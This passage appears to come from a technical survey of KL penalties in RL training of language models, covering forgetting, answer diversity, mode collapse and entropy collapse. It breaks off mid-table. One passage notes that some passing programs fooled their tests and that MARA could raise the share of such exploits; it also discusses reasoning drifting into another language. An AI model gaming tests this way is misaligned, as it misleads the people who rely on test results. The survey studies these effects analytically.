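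In Dymetman's five-response example, suppose the policy stops giving one of the two wrong answers and raises the probabilities of the right ones from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.15, 0.33 and 0.27. Its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, but its forward KL is infinite because it has dropped a response. Its CoKL is zero because the right answers have kept their proportions relative to one another. If the policy instead gave each right answer a probability of 0.25, CoKL would be 0.048 nats.

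Training estimates the new term from samples:

1. Before training on the new task, the reference model writes eight responses to each of a set of stored prompts. A program checks them, and the developer discards any prompt without a right response.
2. During training, the current policy writes eight new responses to some of the stored prompts, and the program checks those too.
3. The update raises the average log-probability of the reference model's right responses and lowers that of the policy's own right responses.

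When the policy and the reference model give the right answers in the same proportions, the two halves of step 3 cancel on average. If the policy now favours one solution, that solution appears more often among its own responses, so the update makes it less likely. If none of the policy's responses is right, the update trains it on the reference model's right answers.

The researchers tested CoKL on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on maths, then on general chat with a learned reward. During the chat stage, every KL penalty applied only to stored maths prompts, so the experiment did not test an ordinary penalty on the chat prompts. The maths scores below are average accuracies in per cent, and the chat scores are average rewards.

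| Penalty in the chat stage | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Chat, 0.6B | Chat, 1.7B | Chat, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 | −12.9 | −8.9 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 35.0 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 37.5 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, all answers | 34.4 | 41.2 | 23.6 | 61.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| Forward KL, right answers only | 36.8 | 52.2 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 36.7 | 51.1 |
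| CoKL | 36.4 | 52.5 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 38.1 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its ability in maths. CoKL preserved most of that ability, and the model still learned chat as well as it did without a penalty. But most of the retention seems to come from training on the reference model's right answers. Forward KL on right answers also trains on them, and it scores within half a point of CoKL in maths at every model size. When the researchers removed these answers from CoKL's update on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, almost all the benefit for maths disappeared.

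CoKL's advantage over forward KL on right answers is clearer in chat, where it was 5.1 points on the smallest model but only 0.2 points on the largest. The chat scores come from a reward model, and they correlated only moderately (0.40) with separate ratings by GPT-5.6 Sol. Reverse KL may have done poorly on the largest model partly because the researchers tuned its coefficient on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

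In theory, CoKL can miss a loss of old skills when the new task differs from the old one. A policy that solves half as many maths problems as before has no CoKL penalty if its right answers stay in the same proportions to one another. The proof that the best policy under CoKL always answers correctly assumes that the reward covers the same prompts as the penalty, but a chat reward doesn't test maths. The researchers tried adding a term meant to raise the maths success rate whenever it fell below the reference model's. This did not consistently improve retention, so the gap may have mattered little in these runs.

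### Readable reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answer or can be verified. Its research questions concern the reward and earlier supervised training, not the KL penalty.

A KL penalty can fail to keep reasoning readable, even though it applies to every token of the reasoning, because a lasting change of language can incur only a small penalty. Suppose the reference model reasons in a second language in one in 1,000 responses to English prompts. A policy that always reasons in that language, and otherwise follows the reference model, has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the response is. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.007, so switching increases the objective if it raises the success rate by more than 0.7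 percentage points. Most of the divergence comes from starting the pattern, as with Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher.

A small KL penalty should discourage gibberish far more than fluent reasoning in another language, because the reference model would keep assigning low probability to garbled text. If the garbling added 1 nat per token over 1,000 tokens, the penalty at the same β would be 1, as large as the whole reward for a right answer.

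Lai and colleagues' POPE scores are the closest experimental evidence. Reasoning before answering raised the score from 84.0% to 88.5% for the model trained with the penalty, but lowered it from 87.6% to 74.2% for the model trained without it. The penalty therefore seems to have kept the reasoning useful. However, POPE scores the answers, not the clarity of the reasoning, and none of the forgetting experiments above compares language mixing or legibility with and without the KL term.

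## Does a KL penalty keep answers diverse?

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's mix of answers, so it can preserve variety but doesn't add any among equally good answers. Preserving variety may require a β high enough to reduce accuracy. Some researchers treat the penalty as a safeguard against mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few kinds of answer when many others are equally good. Others argue that the penalised objective itself leads to collapse.

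### Two standards of diversity

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, conclude that the penalty preserves diversity but reduces accuracy somewhat. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at common settings the best policy under the objective often produces only one kind of answer. If so, even perfect training would produce a model that lacks diversity.

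The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different standards of diversity. Suppose the reference model gives one right answer 15 times as often as another. A policy that keeps this ratio preserves the reference model's diversity, but it fails the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues, who count a policy as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Both standards differ from token-level entropy, which can stay high when a model words a single solution in many ways.

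### Reward gaps and reference probabilities

The main tool in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis is the earlier formula for the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the optimal policy. In logarithms, it is

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model assigns both answers the same probability, the first term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy depends only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the answer with the higher reward is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. For example, a reward model might score two good poems 0.9 and 0.8, and the optimal policy would then almost never write the second. At β = 0.1, the ratio would be only 2.7. An entropy bonus without a KL penalty has the same problem, with α in place of β.

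If two answers get equal rewards, as all right answers do under pass/fail reward, the second term is zero, so lowering β doesn't make an unusual right answer more likely relative to a common one. In this case the paper's title overstates the problem, because the optimal policy keeps right answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the policy prefers. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a better answer has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when

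β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

| β | Probability of the better answer divided by that of the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 billion |

In their simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1, as the formula predicts. The two probabilities stay within a factor of 2 only while β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. If there were just two good answers, a developer could aim for that range. With many good answers, each pair has its own balancing point, and usually no single β balances every pair.

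### Why training can collapse further than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to reply with 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. They tried several KL coefficients, including 0.001 and 0.03. All but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula doesn't predict this, because with equal rewards the optimal policy would keep the two numbers in their original proportions.

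Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They treat each final answer as one option, with probability p and advantage a, and follow the exact gradient of the expected reward. The ratio between answers i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The update multiplies each answer's advantage by its current probability. When two answers are equally good, it therefore reinforces the more common one more strongly, making it even more common.

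Suppose that a policy gives two right answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.7. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.7, so the right-hand side of the equation is 0.07 and the ratio between their probabilities starts to rise from 2:1. Solving the equation gives a ratio of about 5:1 when the policy is right 90% of the time, 14:1 at 99%, and 43:1 at 99.9%. The advantages shrink as the wrong answer becomes less likely, so these later increases take longer and longer.

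Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, and that KL penalties and entropy bonuses only work against it. They present the equation as holding even with such terms, but it describes the gradient of the expected reward alone, and a KL penalty adds its own terms to the gradient. If the reference model's ratio is 2 to 1, the optimum of the penalised objective has that ratio too, so a strong enough penalty can counteract the drift.

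Expected reward also doesn't favour an uneven mix of solutions, since every policy that is always right scores the same. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* and attribute the concentration to the training dynamics. They add that it is hard to reverse, because as a solution becomes rare, it appears in fewer of the model's samples and its expected contribution to the update approaches zero.

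### Paying more for rare right answers

Both GX-Chen and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues propose changing the reward so that a rare good answer earns more than a common one. The method from GX-Chen and colleagues, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for good answers. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

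r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

while the rewards of the other answers stay the same. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers become equally likely. The adjustment can be tiny. At β = 0.001, a right answer that is 15 times rarer than the anchor gains only 0.0027. In terms of the earlier algebra, MARA removes the pull towards the reference model among good answers and keeps the entropy bonus that the KL penalty contains.

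On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness. The benefits were less clear on harder tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat data with a learned reward, then counted how many distinct kinds of response it gave to creative questions. The average was 4.0 before training, 3.9 after an ordinary policy-gradient method, 4.1 with MARA and a reverse KL penalty, and 4.6 with MARA and a forward KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, and only the last average differs from the starting one by more than that. A measure of how much the responses differed in meaning fell under every method. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm.

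MARA also raises the probability of rare exploits, because it treats every response above the threshold as equally good. In the earlier coding example, one in ten passing programs used a trick to fool the tests, and the KL-penalised optimum kept that proportion. Under MARA's optimum, the proportion would depend on how many different tricks and genuine solutions exist, and could be much higher.

Inverse probability scaling, Sinha and colleagues' remedy, uses the current policy's frequencies instead of the reference model's. It divides each response's reward by the share of the sampled group that gave the same final answer. Suppose six of eight responses give right answer A, one gives right answer B and one is wrong. Each A response gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the B response gets 1/0.125, or 8. The total reward for each answer is now the same, so being more common no longer gives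 A an advantage.

The method was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model tries to find every hypothesis that fits the data. The baseline was GRPO with the same KL penalty.

| Task | Hypotheses found with GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, and they show that the baseline's KL penalty did not prevent low coverage. But the method requires a program that detects when two responses give the same answer. If every response in a group counts as different, the scaling multiplies all their rewards by the same number and doesn't favour rare answers. The results also varied with group size, from 18% to 44% on causal graphs, because small groups give poor estimates of how common an answer is.

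The method also changes the policy that training works toward. Without a KL penalty, that policy gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have a reward of 0.1 each, the policy gives the best answer only about 9% of the time. This is less of a problem with pass/fail rewards, where wrong answers get a reward of zero.

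### Does reverse KL seek one mode?

Many researchers expect reverse KL to concentrate a policy on one kind of answer and forward KL to make it cover every kind. The usual illustration is fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, because spreading it over both would put probability in the gap between them. Minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both, because missing either peak would make the divergence large.

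GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because a bell curve can't match a distribution with two peaks. When they fitted a more flexible distribution, both directions of KL recovered both peaks. A language model is also much more flexible than a bell curve, but that doesn't guarantee diverse answers. In Dymetman's small experiments, a policy that could not represent its target concentrated on a few answers under reverse KL.

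They also argue that the direction of the penalty affects diversity less than its strength and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities do. The formulas support this for pass/fail rewards, because forward KL also keeps right answers in the reference model's proportions. With graded rewards, the direction can matter more. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, then with β at 0.001 the optimal policy favours the better answer by about 10⁴³ to 1 under reverse KL but only 200 to 1 under forward KL. The forward-KL policy would therefore probably give the other answer at least once in 256 samples.

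Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that reverse KL is a primary cause of lost diversity in RLVR. Their method, DPH-RL, uses other divergences and works as follows:

1. Before training, the reference model attempts each problem eight times. Problems that it nearly always solves go into one set, and the rest go into another.
2. On the harder problems, the policy trains on the reward with no divergence penalty.
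3. On the problems that the reference model has mastered, the policy trains only to stay close to the reference model, using right answers stored in step 1.

With forward KL, step 3 amounts to supervised training on the stored answers. The alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference model from an equal mixture of the two.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They tested it on Bird (the benchmark closest to the training data), Spider (another set of database questions) and six sets of maths problems. The maths column averages pass@k over the six sets, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages.

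| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Every method improved the model's single-attempt accuracy on Bird but reduced the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts. Forward and reverse KL limited this loss about equally well. Forward KL had a clear advantage only on Spider and maths, which were further from the training data.

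These comparisons don't isolate the direction of the KL divergence. DPH-RL also trains on the reference model's right answers, and in the CoKL experiments such training seemed to account for most of the retained ability. Li and colleagues tested a family of divergences between reverse and forward KL. The one closest to reverse KL averaged 57.9% on maths, much nearer to forward KL's 61.0% than to reverse KL's 48.5%, so something other than direction probably explains much of the gap between forward and reverse KL. Direction still seems to have some effect, because moving towards forward KL within the family steadily raised pass@16, from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider.

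The strength of the penalty also mattered, as GX-Chen and colleagues would expect. With a weight of 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon version scored 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider at pass@16, about the same as GRPO, and it beat GRPO only at higher weights. Applying the divergence to every training problem raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the original model's score, but lowered single-attempt accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

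RL does not always lower pass@k. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, its average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon. On AIME 2025, a hard set, all four methods scored lower than the original model.

### Counting different solutions

Pass@k is an indirect measure of diversity. It can fall because a model has forgotten how to solve a problem, and it can be perfect for a model that always gives the same right answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore built ModeBench, a set of tasks with many right answers, where a program checks each response and also identifies which solution it contains. Their measure of diversity is the probability that two right responses to the same problem contain different solutions:

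1 − Σ q²

where each q is one solution's share of the right responses. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.18.

High accuracy did not guarantee diversity on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts at one level of the benchmark, yet eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. RLVR also reduced diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL algorithms on five kinds of task, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 cases. The number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to 22 after one of the training runs.

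Pass@k also fell somewhat on ordinary maths problems. On AMC23, a set of American competition problems, pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% after training with Dr. GRPO. It was 85.0% with MaxRL, an algorithm that gives right answers more weight when they are scarce. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect pass@k even when the KL penalty stays the same.

### When the penalty helps

Wang and colleagues studied the penalty in a setting simple enough to analyse. They trained a one-layer network to find paths between points in a random graph, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but the variety of its paths kept falling until it gave only one for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new problems then fell too. With a penalty, it continued to find many paths but made more mistakes on the training problems. Raising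 β increased both effects.

Their theory explains the trade-off. When training settles, each next step that the policy still takes has a probability proportional to the base model's probability times exp(p/β), where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid path. The penalty keeps a valid but unusual step from becoming either too rare or very common. A capable base model already gives valid steps a high probability, so the penalty preserves variety with little effect on learning. The penalty holds back learning when the base model is weak and doesn't give valid steps a high probability.

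Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain conflicting reports about the KL penalty. However, all their policy-gradient runs in these tests started from the same base model, so their contrast between capable and weak models is based on theory.

Experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues give some support to the idea that a KL penalty keeps answers diverse. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO and tried six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. In the PantryPlan task, the model chooses ingredients that meet nutritional limits, and in MathIR, it solves algebra problems step by step. The table also includes a method they call replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally.

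| Method | PantryPlan diversity | PantryPlan pass@8 | MathIR diversity | MathIR pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.000 | 0.53 | 0.000 | 0.46 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The pass@8 scores without a penalty are rough because they come from a separate test with only two runs per task, but the contrast between the two tasks is large. In PantryPlan, the penalty kept diversity at about its level before training, a score of 0.91, and pass@8 was much higher than without a penalty. In MathIR, diversity was low even with the penalty, and pass@8 was less than half of what it was without one.

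The starting model's ability may explain the difference. Before training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of PantryPlan problems within eight attempts but only 23% of MathIR problems. If the 0.5-billion-parameter model had similar strengths, the penalty kept it close to a useful reference model in PantryPlan and a poor one in MathIR, as Wang and colleagues' theory would predict.

Replay can preserve only solutions that the model finds during training, but it did better than any of the KL penalties on graph colouring. A KL penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity led to lower accuracy, averaged over the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the original model's diversity. The penalty did better in Python and PantryPlan, where the original model already gave varied answers. But β = 0.3 is 300 times the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, so a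 penalty of ordinary strength may preserve much less diversity.

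## Why does entropy fall during training, and can the update be changed to slow it?

Entropy falls because RL mostly makes likely tokens more likely. When the tokens a model already favours also tend to have a high advantage, each update shifts more probability to them. Developers can slow the fall by treating a small share of tokens differently or by loosening one of PPO's two clipping bounds. This often helps a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts at each, but a run's entropy doesn't reliably predict its accuracy.

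Entropy here means the token-level average that training programs usually log, not the variety among whole answers. When it falls to near zero, researchers call this "entropy collapse". *DAPO* (2025) reports it in early runs with PPO and GRPO, where the sampled responses within some groups became nearly identical. Entropy also falls outside mathematics, as in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where a search agent's entropy went from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

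### The covariance of log-probability and advantage

A language model computes a score, or logit, z_i for every token i, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities: π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Suppose an update adds a small amount δ_i to each logit. The probabilities then change by approximately

Δπ_i = π_i(δ_i − δ̄)

where δ̄ is the policy's average of δ. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. Putting the changes into the definition of entropy gives

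ΔH ≈ −Σ π_i(δ_i − δ̄) log π_i = −Cov(log π, δ)

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to get the larger increases, and entropy then falls.

The size of δ depends on the algorithm. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give two cases. Under the natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the probabilities, δ_i is the step size η times the token's advantage A_i. The change in entropy is therefore

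ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π, A)

Under the ordinary policy gradient, δ_i is ηπ_iA_i, so π·A replaces A in the covariance. Both results assume that each context has its own logits, but in a real network all contexts share weights.

The earlier policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.802 nats. If the first token has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the expected reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. If only the third token has a reward of 1, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9. The table shows one natural-gradient update with a step size of 0.1 in each case.

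| Rewarded token | Covariance | Predicted change in entropy | New policy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.312 | −0.031 | (0.721, 0.186, 0.093) | −0.032 |
| Third | −0.150 | +0.015 | (0.693, 0.198, 0.109) | +0.015 |

The ordinary policy gradient gives covariances of 0.099 and −0.032, so entropy moves in the same directions but more slowly.

Rewarding a rare token raises entropy only at first. If training keeps raising the third token's logit, entropy peaks at 0.99 nats when the token's probability reaches 0.37, then falls as that token becomes dominant. In general, raising a single logit increases entropy only while that token's probability is below e^(−H), where H is the current entropy in nats.

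Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort updates into four cases:

| | In a right answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A model mostly samples likely tokens, so training on right answers mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on right answers, but stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

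For both kinds of answer, the effect on entropy depends on whether the model's confidence is justified. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. It stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's preferred answers were usually right, and smaller on hard ones.

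How well the covariance predicts entropy depends on how researchers calculate it. Hao and colleagues compared Cui and colleagues' estimate with the measured entropy change at individual tokens and found almost no correlation, at most 0.05 on three models. Their own estimate, which accounts for the entropy at each position and for clipping, had a correlation of about 0.4. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) calculated the covariance over the whole vocabulary in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, and it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between saved checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. The general formula therefore seems sound, but estimates from a batch of sampled tokens can be very rough.

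### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues studied how entropy and accuracy change together without any measure to keep entropy from falling. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They used four RL algorithms, including GRPO, and by default set the KL penalty coefficient to zero.

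Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then declined towards zero. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for an average of 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added little to performance.

Within each run, a simple formula related accuracy R to entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

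The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on performance. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats, and at most 50%. Most of the possible improvement has therefore happened by the time entropy falls to 0.1 nats.

The researchers also fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Three algorithms that calculate advantages differently gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

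A good forecast doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain, or that a run with more entropy would pass the ceiling. Entropy and performance both change steadily in one direction during these runs, so a curve with two adjustable constants can fit them closely whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training methods have shown different entropy patterns. They also found no relationship between entropy and performance when they intervened to control entropy, so the ceiling describes runs without such intervention.

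### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Two familiar remedies did not help. Adding an entropy bonus was sensitive to its coefficient and did not beat the baselines, and a KL penalty towards the reference model stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. Cui and colleagues therefore tried to change only the updates that do most to lower entropy. They gave each sampled token a score:

(its log-probability − the batch average) × (its advantage − the batch average)

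The scores are extremely uneven. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

The first remedy, Clip-Cov, removes some high-scoring tokens from the update:

1. Find the tokens with scores between 1 and 5.
2. Choose some of them at random, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch.
3. Leave the chosen tokens out of the gradient, so they don't contribute to the update.

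The second, KL-Cov, keeps every token but penalizes those with the highest scores, the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty measures distance from the old policy, not from the reference model.

The highest scores probably belong to rare tokens in wrong answers, although Cui and colleagues describe the danger as coming from likely tokens with high advantages. A log-probability can't exceed zero, but it can be very negative. Suppose the batch averages are −0.3 for log-probability and zero for advantage. With eight responses per problem, GRPO's largest possible advantage is 2.65, so a token with probability 1 scores at most 0.79, too low for Clip-Cov to select. A token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −1 scores 4.3. Under these assumptions, Clip-Cov would slow the fall in entropy by blocking updates that make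 rare tokens even less likely.

The table gives the reported average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov gained 2.0 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one. On the larger model's hardest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it gained about 15 points. The reported averages don't equal the plain means of the seven scores. With plain means, KL-Cov's gains stay the same, but Clip-Cov's gain on the smaller model rises from 1.8 points to 2.7, above KL-Cov's.

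After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, provides scripts for running KL-Cov on both model sizes.

### How clipping changes entropy

PPO's two clipping bounds affect entropy in opposite directions. With the usual bounds of 20%, the upper bound removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 within a batch. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which a probability can't reach. The upper bound therefore mainly limits probability increases for rare tokens in correct answers, and those increases would raise entropy.

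The lower bound protects rare tokens in wrong answers, whose further decline would lower entropy.

*DAPO* introduced "clip-higher", which raises only the upper bound, usually from 20% to 28%. A rare token whose probability rises by the maximum in every batch then goes from 0.01 to 0.1 in 10 batches instead of 13. DAPO leaves the lower bound at 20% because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

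Hao and colleagues confirmed that clipping mostly affected low-probability tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run. Loosening the upper clipping bound slowed or reversed the fall in entropy, and loosening the lower bound made the fall worse.

With real rewards, however, clipping and the reward both change entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards. Random advantages have no covariance with log-probability on average, so the formula predicts no change in entropy without clipping. With both clipping bounds at 20%, entropy fell. Tightening the upper bound lowered it further, while tightening the lower bound raised it. Entropy also fell under random rewards in Llama and Olmo models.

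The effect depends on how concentrated a trained model's probabilities are. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.95 and all the others share 0.05. If an update lowers the first to 0.93, the others rise to a combined 0.07, an increase of 40%. This puts them past PPO's upper bound, so further reward for them has no effect on the update. If the first token rises to 0.965 instead, the others fall by 30%, and further punishment of them has no effect. In both cases clipping acts on the rare tokens. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, which give nearly uniform probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant.

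They also tested a single update with real rewards, starting from identical copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. Turning on the upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and turning on the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006. The directions predicted by the simplified theory therefore also hold in a real network with a standard optimiser.

Park and colleagues found that removing a bound entirely changed how many problems a model could solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and tested it on four maths benchmarks.

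| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper bound | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower bound | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Without the upper bound, the model solved more problems within 32 attempts but was no more accurate on a single attempt. In separate runs with real rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell less without the upper bound than with both bounds, but it still fell, so clipping can't be the only cause.

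KL-Cov's published loss leaves out PPO's clipping. Given this result, some of its gain over GRPO may come from removing the upper clipping bound rather than from penalising the highest-scoring tokens.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training, also found that clip-higher helped retain entropy. In Cui and colleagues' runs, however, clip-higher improved performance early on but then became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and declined. One possible weakness is that it loosens the limit for likely tokens too. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the upper bound depend on the token's probability, with more room for rare tokens and less for likely ones. This made entropy rise steadily, while applying the same idea to the lower bound made it fall steadily. A developer can therefore raise entropy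 early in a run and lower it later.

### Entropy flow

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues estimate how much each token's update raises or lowers entropy, then compare the total increase with the total decrease. They call the balance between the two "entropy flow".

In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, decreases in entropy far outweighed increases during the first 50 steps, and entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. With clip-higher, the tokens still clipped at the upper bound would mostly have raised entropy if they had not been clipped, while those clipped at the lower bound would mostly have lowered it. This agrees with Park and colleagues' results.

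Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with only one update per batch. The current and old policies are then identical at the update, so nothing is clipped. Entropy collapsed almost exactly as before. Clipping can speed up or slow down the fall, but reinforcing correct answers that are already probable is enough to cause it.

Their remedy, OPEFO, rescales the two groups of updates so that their estimated effects cancel. If U is the total increase in entropy and D is the total decrease, the method sets

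λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

It then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If U is 2 and D is 6, for example, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 3. The method recalculates λ for every batch.

OPEFO kept entropy steady and averaged 52.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. But GRPO with one update per batch reached 50.1% even though its entropy collapsed, slightly above clip-higher's 49.8%. It also beat clip-higher at pass@32 on all four benchmarks where the researchers measured it. Most of OPEFO's advantage over ordinary GRPO therefore came from using fresh samples and the matching learning rate, not from preserving entropy. OPEFO's remaining 2.3-point lead may be somewhat unreliable, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks.

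### Is entropy a good guide to performance?

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on the same 8,000 problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods included GTPO and EP-GRPO, two variants of GRPO that use entropy to adjust the update. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in one attempt and within 64 attempts.

| Method | 3B, one attempt | 3B, pass@64 | 7B, one attempt | 7B, pass@64 |
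|---|---|---|---|---|
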